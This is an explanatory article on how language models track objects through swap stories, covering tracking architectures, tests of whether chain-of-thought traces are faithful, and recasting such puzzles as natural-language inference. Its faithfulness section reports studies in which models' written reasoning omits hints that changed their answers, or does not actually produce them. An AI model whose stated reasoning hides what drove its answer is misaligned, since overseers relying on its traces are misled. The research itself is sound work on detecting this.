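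In a swap story, Alice's final object may depend on a swap that mentions neither her nor the object, so looking up sentences would not be enough. The same probes could show how pretrained models handle such stories. If a model combines swaps in pairs, the probes should detect the joint effect of two neighbouring swaps in its middle layers before the question appears.

The study's results also suggest why written steps help. In Code Llama, the information stored at the box number about which object was removed from which box became harder to read as the story got longer, while the cruder mark on the object stayed clear. Writing out intermediate states would let the model use the more detailed information over short distances, before it fades. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The largest model they examined has 70 billion parameters, so the leading reasoning models of 2026 may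 work differently.

### Architectures built for tracking

The mathematics of state-space models suggests a way to make them better at tracking. A swap can be written as a matrix. If the state lists the objects of Alice, Bob and Claire, this matrix exchanges the first two:

| | Alice before | Bob before | Claire before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice after | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob after | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claire after | 0 | 0 | 1 |

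Mamba can't use this matrix because it isn't diagonal, and S4 can't use different matrices for different swaps. Merrill and colleagues changed S4 so that each token can produce any matrix. A one-layer version of the new model learned the five-item problem at every length they tested, like a recurrent network. The model can also multiply the matrices in pairs, so it doesn't have to process the tokens one at a time. They left open whether the design would work in a large language model, partly because multiplying many unrestricted matrices can make training unstable.

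Another obstacle is the amount of computation that full matrices require. By the ordinary method, multiplying two full matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, while multiplying two diagonal ones takes 1,000. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) proposes a compromise, using matrices that are mostly zeros. The swap matrix above shows why this could be enough. It has a single 1 in each column, and so does the product of any two such matrices. Multiplying two of them takes only one multiplication per column, about as many as in the diagonal case, but the result still depends on their order.

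*Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) describes models that repeat the same computation until the result settles, so the number of layers doesn't fix the amount of computation. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) keeps the transformer but changes how it represents each token's position, so that the representation also depends on the content of the text. Both papers use permutations of five items as a hard case of state tracking.

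Fagnou and colleagues changed attention itself. In an ordinary layer, a table of attention weights A records how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. If a token draws on a second token and the second on a third, the squared table A² links the first to the third, A³ covers three links, and so on. Their layer, called ChaCAL, adds up chains of every length:

A + γA² + γ²A³ + … = A(I − γA)⁻¹,

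where I is the identity matrix and γ, a number below 1, gives longer chains less weight. They usually set γ to 0.9. Because tokens draw only on earlier tokens, a computer can calculate the result efficiently without adding the terms one by one.

A single ChaCAL layer followed every reference in the first task correctly, while a model with ordinary layers needed five. For the boxes task, the model has one ordinary layer before the ChaCAL layer to interpret the sentences. On the harder version, this two-layer model got every box right in 99.1% of stories, compared with 58.8% for two ordinary layers and 97.0% for five. It also trained about 1.7 times as fast as the five-layer model. On a version closer to the original boxes task, it scored 70.6%, while five ordinary layers reached 84.6%. Most instructions in that version name the objects, so the ChaCAL layer has fewer long chains to follow.

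These results come from small models trained on the tracking task, and doing better on it doesn't guarantee a better language model. When Fagnou and colleagues put the new attention into GPT-2 and trained it briefly on web text, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 21.5, compared with 20.2 for GPT-2 with ordinary attention after the same training. The comparison gave ordinary attention an advantage, because GPT-2's weights had originally been trained with it. Fagnou and colleagues also suggest that large models already have enough layers for most of the tracking that ordinary text requires.

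## Whether the written steps account for the answer

A model may list what everyone has after each swap and then give the right answer. This list, which researchers call a trace, can seem to explain the answer. A trace can be good in three different ways. It is correct if every line follows from the story and the earlier lines. It is plausible if it looks like a solution to someone who doesn't check each line. The answer depends on it if different lines would have led to a different answer.

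Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Checking the lines against the story shows whether they are correct, but not whether the trace is faithful. A model could solve a three-person item with the rule about swap patterns and then write out the three correct swaps because solutions usually look like that, even though its answer didn't depend on them. Another model could leave out a swap and read its answer off the last line, so its trace would contain an error but still show how it got the answer.

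### Right answers after wrong steps

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had people mark the first mistake in reasoning traces by Google's PaLM 2 for the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset, described in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Of the 300 traces for the shuffled-objects task, 255 had a wrong answer and 45 had a right one, and 260 contained a mistake. Even if all 255 traces with wrong answers contained a mistake, at least five of the 45 with right answers did too. The same calculation gives at least 39 of 45 for a task about working out the order of objects from clues. For this model, a right answer was a much better sign of a correct trace on the shuffled-objects task than on the ordering task.

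Mistakes can cancel out by accident. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), ChatGPT sometimes changed a wrong state back to the right one at a step that described no such change, and did so more often as the number of steps grew. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that a model may also correct itself deliberately when its reasoning allows backtracking.

Tyen and colleagues also had PaLM 2 redo the first wrong step and continue from there. This corrected 44% of the wrong answers on shuffled objects, compared with 20% when it restarted from a randomly chosen step, so the faulty step mattered for many of the answers. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 models on search problems. The models often confused a new state with one already visited, and correcting one such entry fixed 22 to 45 percentage points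 more of the failed attempts than having the model retry from the same place.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that plausible written steps can leave out what determined the answer. They added hints, such as a suggested answer, to BBH questions. The hints changed the models' answers, but the explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the hints.

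*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives models a simple hint, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by one of the options. It picks that option at random from those the model did not choose without the hint. It then looks only at cases where the model switches to the suggested option, because the hint probably affected those answers. The paper argues that a reasoning trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

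The earlier item about coloured balls shows how this could happen. Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob, which leaves Bob with yellow. Suppose a hint suggests pink. A model that skips the first swap and does the other two correctly will answer pink. That answer follows from the written steps, and different steps would have changed the answer, but the trace doesn't explain why the model skipped a swap. So an unmentioned hint shows that the explanation is incomplete, but the steps may still have produced the answer.

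Reasoning models mention some hints far more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A harmful hint may conflict with the model's own working, which gives the model something to discuss, while a helpful one can pass unnoticed. If so, hints are hardest to detect from the written steps when the answer is right.

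### Cutting and corrupting the steps

A more direct test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the trace short and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. They summarized each test as a score that is 0 if the answer never changes and rises the more often it does:

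| Task | Accuracy gain from written steps | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 15.3 points | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its written steps for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, where it got 96% right with or without the steps. The steps' effect on accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used them. On LogiQA, for example, the steps barely raised accuracy, but changing them often changed the answer.

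Two other tests checked whether a trace could help in hidden ways. Replacing it with a row of dots was no better than answering at once, so extra computing time alone did not explain the gains. Rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. In a separate experiment on addition, the written steps changed the answer more often when the sums were harder, and less often in larger models.

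None of the eight tasks involved swaps, but the mistake test is easy to apply to them. In the item with the coloured balls, a researcher could replace the state after the first swap with the starting state, as if that swap had never happened:

| Line of the trace | Original: Alice, Bob, Claire | Edited: Alice, Bob, Claire |
|---|---|---|
| After Claire and Alice swap | pink, blue, yellow | yellow, blue, pink |
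| After Alice and Bob swap | blue, pink, yellow | blue, yellow, pink |
| After Claire and Bob swap | blue, yellow, pink | blue, pink, yellow |

The researcher changes only the first line and lets the model write the rest. If the model answers that Bob has the pink ball, it almost certainly continued from the edited line. If it answers that he has the yellow ball, it may have ignored the line, noticed the mistake or used a shortcut, such as applying only the middle swap.

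The choice of edit matters too. Bob ends up with whatever Claire has after the first swap, so a model that follows the trace exactly would still give the right answer if the edit exchanged Alice's and Bob's balls in that line. The other four possible wrong states at that point would change Bob's final ball. Researchers therefore have to work out what answer each edit should produce. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) does this by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps.

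Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a finer measure than whether the answer changes. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and measured the model's margin, the difference between its score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one:

loss = 100 × (margin with original steps − margin with corrupted steps) / |margin with original steps|.

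If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. On a set of logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B had an average loss of 84%. Gemma 2 9B got 99% of the problems right, but its average loss was −52.5%, so corrupting its steps made it more confident in the right answer on average. A model can therefore get nearly every problem right with written steps even when its answers don't depend on them.

A model can also fail despite having useful information. On a bracket-tracking task, Ye and colleagues could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's internal numbers 82% of the time, but Gemma's accuracy was 0%. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) recovered right answers to arithmetic problems from runs whose written steps had led to wrong ones. The method copies internal numbers from one run into another and counts a problem as solved if any of many attempts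 succeeds, so the test is lenient. Wrong written steps are therefore weak evidence about what the model has worked out internally.

### Reasoning models that notice the mistake

Newer models often detect inserted errors, which makes an unchanged answer harder to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), nine open reasoning models continued from their own traces after another model had added a wrong step. One of the three problem sets came from five BBH tasks, including shuffled objects with seven people, though the results are not broken down by task. QwQ-32B was still right 99.8% of the time with one wrong step and 99.1% with five. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63% to 46%.

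In Lanham and colleagues' test, an unchanged answer counts as a sign that the model was not using its trace. Here the models often wrote "Wait" and corrected the error, so they had evidently read it. Researchers have to look at how the trace continues to interpret an unchanged answer, because a model that openly rejects the false line and recalculates may depend on its later steps as much as one that never saw an error.

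Von Recum and colleagues consider expressions of doubt central to recovery. But adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the share of problems solved in most attempts by less than one percentage point. Many models were already close to 100%, which left little room to improve, but the result gives no evidence that the word itself helps much. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, rewording the trace was the most consistently harmful change. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then often stopped sooner. Some of the rewording also changed the meaning, since GPT-5.1 judged only 92% of a sample from the BBH set equivalent to the original.

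These experiments included only problems that the models had solved, as did those by Ye and colleagues. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can make traces look more faithful. Let C be 1 if a model solves the original problem and A be 1 if its answer changes as it should after an edit. The difference between the faithfulness score on solved problems and the score on all problems is

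Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where the covariance is positive if the two successes tend to occur together. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 swap problems and responds correctly to the edit in 60 of those 80, but in only five of the other 20. Its score is 75% on the solved problems and 65% on all of them. In their main experiment, which gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, the difference was 7.4 points. Differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of it, so a swap test that mixes short and long stories could have the same problem.

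### Detectors that judge the steps

Some programs are designed to detect wrong answers from the traces. In a May 2026 study that used the shuffled-objects task, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested whether such detectors respond to the reasoning or to the final answer. They collected ten traces per problem from each of five models and changed them in two ways. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one but leaves the steps unchanged, while REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer. A detector that relies on the steps should still identify the responses that were originally wrong.

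The table shows how often a detector ranks a wrong response as more suspicious than a right one on the shuffled-objects task. Random guessing would give 50%. RACE is an existing detector that compares reasoning and answers across the traces, and TRACT is the researchers' own detector.

| Model that wrote the traces | RACE: FORCE | RACE: REMOVE | TRACT: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 55% | 77% |
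| GPT-OSS 120B | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| Nemotron 30B | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| Nova Pro | 41% | 47% | 45% |

RACE's results change a great deal for some models even though the steps are the same, so they must depend partly on the answers. TRACT's results don't change at all, because it is designed to discard the answer lines before calculating a score.

TRACT does not check any swaps either. It counts things like question marks, words such as "maybe" and the length of each step, and measures how much vocabulary the ten traces share. Suppose a line correctly gives Alice the pink ball and Bob the blue one. Exchanging "pink" and "blue" makes the line false but leaves all these measurements, and therefore TRACT's score, unchanged. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing their two tests doesn't prove that a detector verifies the steps. Such an edit would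 be a useful third test.

A detector can still be useful without checking the reasoning. On Nemotron's original traces, combining TRACT with a measure of how often the ten answers agreed raised its score from 84% to 97%. The combination would help someone decide which answers to trust, but it doesn't show how the model reached them.

Language models can check the written steps for mistakes themselves. In von Recum and colleagues' tests on the shuffled-objects traces from BIG-Bench Mistake, OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake, or correctly found none, 92% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had already reached 91% in 2023 when Tyen and colleagues had it reason about each step separately. Always answering "no mistake" would score 13%, so the models' accuracy clearly depends on what the steps say. They can establish that a trace is correct, but even a correct trace may not have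 influenced the answer.

### When a model cannot do without its steps

One reply to these doubts is that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, those steps must contribute to the answer, and that a long computation should be harder to fake than a short one.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written steps gives a minimum for how often the steps matter. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems when it answered at once and 84.6% with written steps, so it got at least 75.9% of the problems right only with the steps.

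Yet a model can learn to give right answers after steps that make no sense for the problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems paired with traces from other problems. They learned to write irrelevant traces too, but still answered 82% of new problems correctly. Accuracy depended strongly on length:

| Operations in the problem | Accuracy with irrelevant traces |
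|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Nearly 100% |
| 5 to 7 | 82% to 96% |
| 11 | 30% |
| 15 | 20% |

This supports the reply for longer arithmetic problems, but the reply may not hold for every task. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), some models were trained to solve mazes using examples whose traces came from other mazes. They did as well as models trained on correct traces, or better, although none of the traces they produced was valid.

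For three swaps the reply is weak. The problem is short enough for a model to solve within its layers, and the three-person items can be answered by a rule that requires no tracking. A model could therefore easily write a correct trace without relying on it for the answer. This depends on the model, though. GPT-3.5 usually failed after three swaps without written steps, so it may well have needed them. Researchers should test each model without steps before they treat its trace as necessary.

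The case that the written steps account for the answer is much stronger when the task involves a few hundred swaps among seven people. There are 5,040 possible arrangements, so a model cannot write correct states line after line by luck. If it also fails without the written steps, and changing one of them changes the answer as it should, that is good evidence that it used them to track the objects. Theory alone can't establish this, because a transformer could in principle combine that many swaps without writing anything.

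On stories with more than 10,000 swaps, a complete trace may not fit within the output limit. If it doesn't, a model that answers correctly must have used a shorter method that leaves most of the swaps out of its trace, such as following only the table named in the question. Researchers can test such a trace by editing swaps in the story. The answer should change when they edit a swap it depends on, but not when they edit one the model skipped as irrelevant.

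## How the three kinds of test relate to natural-language inference evaluation

HANS is itself a natural-language inference test, and researchers can turn a swap story into one by using the story as the premise and a possible answer as the hypothesis. For example:

- Premise: "Alice has the red ball, Bob has the blue ball and Claire has the green ball. Bob and Claire swap balls. At the end, Alice and Bob swap balls."
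- Hypothesis: "Alice has the red ball at the end."

The correct label is "contradiction", because Alice gives the red ball to Bob in the last swap. A model that matches words will predict "entailment", because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

The hypothesis needs the words "at the end". Without them, a reader could accept "Alice has the red ball" because it is true at the start. The past-tense version, "Alice had the red ball", is entailed even though she gives the ball away.

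Converting all three possible answers gives three pairs. Word matching and two shortcuts from the swap task make different errors on them:

| Ball in the hypothesis | Right label | Word matching | Starting object | Own swaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Contradiction | Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Blue | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Green | Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction |

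The temporal-sequence puzzle about Nora can be converted in the same way. The premise is the account of her day. One possible hypothesis, "Nora could have gone to the bookshop from 12pm to 3pm", contradicts the premise because Priya saw her in the library throughout that time. That interval appears in the premise, while the correct one, 9am to 10am, does not, so a model that treats matching words as a sign of entailment would label the pair incorrectly. But a model could still learn the crossing-out shortcut of rejecting every interval that appears in the premise, and it would label all the pairs correctly.

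### What the conversion changes

A seven-person swap item, converted to premise-hypothesis pairs, becomes one entailed pair and six non-entailed ones. Guessing randomly between the two labels scores 50% on average, but always answering "non-entailment" scores 86%.

Suppose a model decides which object Alice has and accepts only the matching hypothesis. If it has the right object, it labels all the pairs correctly. If not, it makes two errors, accepting a false hypothesis and rejecting the true one. A model with accuracy a on the original items, which have m options, therefore scores

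1 − 2(1 − a)/m

on the pairs. The own-swaps shortcut, which gets about 43% of the original seven-person items right, would score 84%. That looks like a good result, but it is lower than the score for rejecting everything.

A fairer version keeps the entailed pair and one randomly chosen non-entailed pair from each story. Always giving the same answer then scores 50%, and the own-swaps shortcut scores about 67%.

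None of these pairs is neutral, because a complete story determines who has what. Neutral pairs would require incomplete stories, such as one in which Alice swaps with "one of the others".

The conversion can also hide which wrong answer a model would have chosen. In the multiple-choice version, a wrong answer of "blue" in the story above suggests that the model followed only Alice's own swaps. If the only hypothesis is about the red ball, a wrong answer of "entailment" suggests that the model ignored the swaps, but "contradiction" does not show which ball the model would have picked. Testing every hypothesis recovers this information and can also expose inconsistent answers, such as saying that Alice has two balls, but it takes up to seven questions per story.

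### Recasting other tests as inference

Researchers have converted many existing resources into NLI pairs, which they call recasting. White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017), in *Inference is Everything*, recast three collections of human judgements about meaning. One contained pronoun problems with two possible answers. "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen" became the premise of two pairs, an entailed one in which the bee wanted pollen and a non-entailed one in which the flower did. The researchers trained a recurrent network on each collection and tested it on new pairs from the same source:

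| Collection | Pairs | Most common label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a word with a paraphrase | 154,605 | 57% | 80.5% |
| Properties of participants in an event | 154,607 | 65% | 80.6% |
| Pronouns | 3,661 | 50% | 49.5% |

White and colleagues conclude that pronouns are the hardest of the three for such models. But the network was trained on only about 2,900 pronoun pairs, compared with about 124,000 in each of the other collections, so a lack of data may explain much of the difference.

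The researchers also tested an SNLI-trained network on the pairs about participants. It made the most errors on hypotheses about whether something had changed by the end of an event, which is close to what tracking tasks test. They suspect that word patterns help little with such hypotheses.

Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, extended the approach to 13 datasets and about 570,000 pairs. Here are four of their results:

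| What the pairs test | Most common label | Trained on these pairs, hypothesis only | Trained on these pairs, both sentences | Trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an event happened | 50.0% | 69.1% | 83.1% | 54.9% |
| What type of thing a name refers to | 50.0% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 53.0% |
| Whether a sentence is a pun | 50.0% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 56.0% |
| Physical and mental properties of events | 50.0% | 76.8% | 88.6% | 45.3% |

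Recasting does not remove shortcuts. "Hong Kong" occurs 130 times in the training pairs about names and is always a location, so a model can judge a hypothesis about what type of entity it is without reading the premise.

The model trained on MNLI scored 70.2% on MNLI itself but did little better than guessing on the pun pairs, and Poliak and colleagues suggest that MNLI may not test these abilities. Unfamiliar wording may also have lowered the score, because hypotheses such as "Kim heard a pun" come from templates and look unlike those in MNLI. After further training on the pun pairs, the same model scored 92.5%, while a model trained only on those pairs scored 60.4%. The MNLI training had therefore helped, even though the first test did not show it.

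### Inference about time

Vashishtha, Poliak and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Reasoning in Natural Language Inference*, recast four datasets about time into more than a million premise-hypothesis pairs. Most of the hypotheses compare when two events started or ended. For example, "We waited until 2:25 PM and then left" entails "The waiting started before the leaving started". The labels distinguish some relations that the temporal-sequence puzzle treats alike. The hypothesis that one event ended before another started is entailed if there is a gap between them, but not if the first ended exactly when the second started.

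These are the results for RoBERTa:

| Pairs | Most common label | Trained on MNLI | Trained on these pairs, hypothesis only | Trained on these pairs, both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration, UDS-Time | 50.0% | 50.3% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Order, UDS-Time | 54.5% | 55.0% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| Order, TempEval3 | 54.6% | 54.9% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| Order, TimeBank-Dense | 50.5% | 51.0% | 68.8% | 94.6% |
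| Order, RED | 52.5% | 53.0% | 52.5% | 80.6% |

After training on MNLI, the model's accuracy on every set was within half a point of what it would get by always choosing the most common label, so it probably gave nearly all pairs the same answer. Training on the temporal pairs helped in most cases, but the 94.5% accuracy on duration is weak evidence of inference. People rarely speak for more than an hour, so a model can guess that "the saying" took less than that without seeing the premise.

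*Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions* (2021), a study of three similar sets, reports slightly better results for models trained on MNLI. It found that they had a basic grasp of the order of points in time, but not of how temporal expressions relate in general.

Later datasets are closer to object-tracking tasks. *An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition* (2023) describes TNLI, in which a model decides whether a follow-up sentence supports, invalidates or leaves open the claim that an earlier action is still going on. As with a swap in an object-tracking task, new information can make an earlier statement out of date.

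Label balance still matters in these newer sets. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) introduces 1,350 pairs each in Chinese and Japanese. In each language, 945 pairs are non-entailed, so a model that rejects every hypothesis would score 70%.

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, designed a temporal test that predicts a specific error, as HANS does. "The boy was running" entails "The boy ran", but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not entail "The carpenter built a gazebo", because the carpenter may never have finished. The test has 100 pairs of each of four kinds. The researchers gave them to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and told the models to rely only on the text:

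| Premise | Right label | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The athletes were running on the track. | Entailment | 97–100% |
| The same, but it started to hail. | Entailment | 85–98% |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | Neutral | 0–47% |
| The same, but a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on. | Contradiction | 3–47% |

Even when the premise described how the work had failed, the models accepted hypotheses such as "the carpenter built the gazebo" in 46% to 75% of cases. Ma and Miyao attribute this to an assumption that people achieve their goals. The models may simply have treated "was building" as equivalent to "built", which would produce the same errors when nothing interrupts the work. Most of the models accepted the hypothesis less often when the premise mentioned a failure, so they took some account of it.

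Explaining the rule in the prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on unfinished work from 47% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy on activities such as running from 97% to 72%. Part of the effect, as with some of the repairs for HANS, was to make the model less likely to answer "entailment".

### One step or many

HANS and the puzzles would test different things even if they were in the same format. A reader can usually settle a HANS pair in one step, by working out a single grammatical relation such as which noun is the subject. In a swap story, each step is easy, but it is hard to get all of them right. Errors on HANS are also informative, because a model that uses a particular heuristic will answer in a predictable way, whereas most published results on swap stories give only overall accuracy.

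A converted swap test could use the predictive design of HANS. Suppose Alice, Bob and Claire start with the red, blue and green balls. Alice and Bob swap, then Bob and Claire, then Alice and Bob again. Bob ends up with the blue ball he started with, while Alice has the green one. "Bob has the blue ball at the end" is therefore entailed and "Alice has the red ball at the end" is not, although both match the starting positions in the opening sentence.

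A model that ignored the swaps would get every entailed pair right and every non-entailed pair wrong, just as a model with the overlap heuristic does on HANS. Both hypotheses have the same premise, so the length of the story could not explain the difference in accuracy. If researchers reported accuracy separately for each label and number of swaps, they could see at how many swaps a model starts to fail and whether it falls back on the starting state.

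### What NLI benchmarks still separate

MNLI used to be one of the most common tests of language models, but Madaan and colleagues found an NLI score in only one paper presenting a large language model, the GPT-3 paper. To test whether such benchmarks were still useful, they used six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Three were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were from Mistral.

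Besides SNLI, MNLI and HANS, the study used ANLI and αNLI. For ANLI, people wrote hypotheses designed to fool a model. In αNLI, a model reads two observations and chooses the more plausible of two explanations for them.

Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. One example improved scores greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Larger models then clearly beat smaller ones from the same family on every benchmark except αNLI, where scores stopped rising at about 85%. No model exceeded 70% on ANLI. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. They do show that the benchmarks could still be used to rank models at the time.

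The benchmarks were less useful for tracking a model's progress during training. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch on two trillion tokens and tested them at intervals. The 8-billion-parameter model never did better than guessing on SNLI, MNLI or HANS. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between training time and accuracy was 0.79 on αNLI but only 0.57 on HANS, so a small change in HANS score during training may mean little.

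More recent studies mostly use NLI to answer narrower questions. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) uses ANLI alongside tests of formal logic to check whether a problem in scoring models also occurs with human-written sentences. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, study word meanings, which HANS leaves out. In one example, a premise about a dog with a ball entails "An animal with a ball" but not "A cat with a ball". Information about how such words relate raised some models' accuracy by more than 10%, especially on non-entailed pairs.

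Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, reverses the approach of HANS by changing the wording while keeping the meaning. One version of the test replaces words with emoji, and another adds a filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the hypothesis. These are the results on SNLI:

| Model | Original | Emoji | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
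| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 85.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.9% | 83.0% | 86.3% |

ELECTRA did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on the original pairs but clearly worse on those with fillers. ELECTRA's tokenizer cannot represent most emoji and replaces them with a marker for unknown text, so the emoji results partly reflect this loss of input rather than the model's inference.

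Strictly logical inference is now easy for many models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Six scored above 95%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. The weakest model scored 47.7 points lower than Gemini, so such a test can still identify weak models but can hardly rank the best ones.

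### When people disagree about the label

Because people disagree about some labels in the standard NLI datasets, the highest achievable accuracy can be well below 100%. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in all of them. In one, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. MNLI's label is neutral, but 66 of 100 people chose entailment, as the model did.

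Those 100 judgements come from ChaosNLI, which collected new labels for parts of SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. The majority of the new labels differs from the original answer for 32% of its MNLI pairs. When scored against the new majority labels, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on these pairs rises from 57.7% to 67.5%, though one Mistral model's falls slightly. The ChaosNLI pairs are harder than most of MNLI, so the share of doubtful labels in MNLI as a whole is probably lower. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that careless workers cannot explain all the disagreement in SNLI and MNLI.

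Researchers can instead compare the full distribution of human labels, P, with a model's probabilities, Q. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)), summed over the labels k. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. On the pair about Liddy's campaign, people chose entailment, neutral and contradiction 66%, 32% and 2% of the time. A model that gave these labels 90%, 8% and 2% would agree with the majority but have a divergence of about 0.07.

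Madaan and colleagues found that larger models came closer to the human distributions and that the divergence fell steadily during training. Even the best models still differed from people much more than two groups of people differed from each other. The divergence could therefore remain a useful measure after accuracy stops rising, but it has no obvious use for swap stories, because each has one right answer that a program works out.

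Written reasoning affects accuracy and closeness to the distribution of human labels differently. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. On the MNLI pairs, reasoning lowered the accuracy of five models but brought six closer to the human distribution. Each model then answered after reading the reasoning of every other model. The choice of reasoning explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy but only 8.7% of the variation in divergence from the human distribution. That divergence depended mostly on the model that gave the answer.

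The 99.5% does not mean that every step of the reasoning mattered. The figure was only 65% with the last tenth of the text removed, and Chen and colleagues note that the reasoning often ends by stating its conclusion, which a model could have copied. Researchers could test this by removing only the sentence that states the answer.
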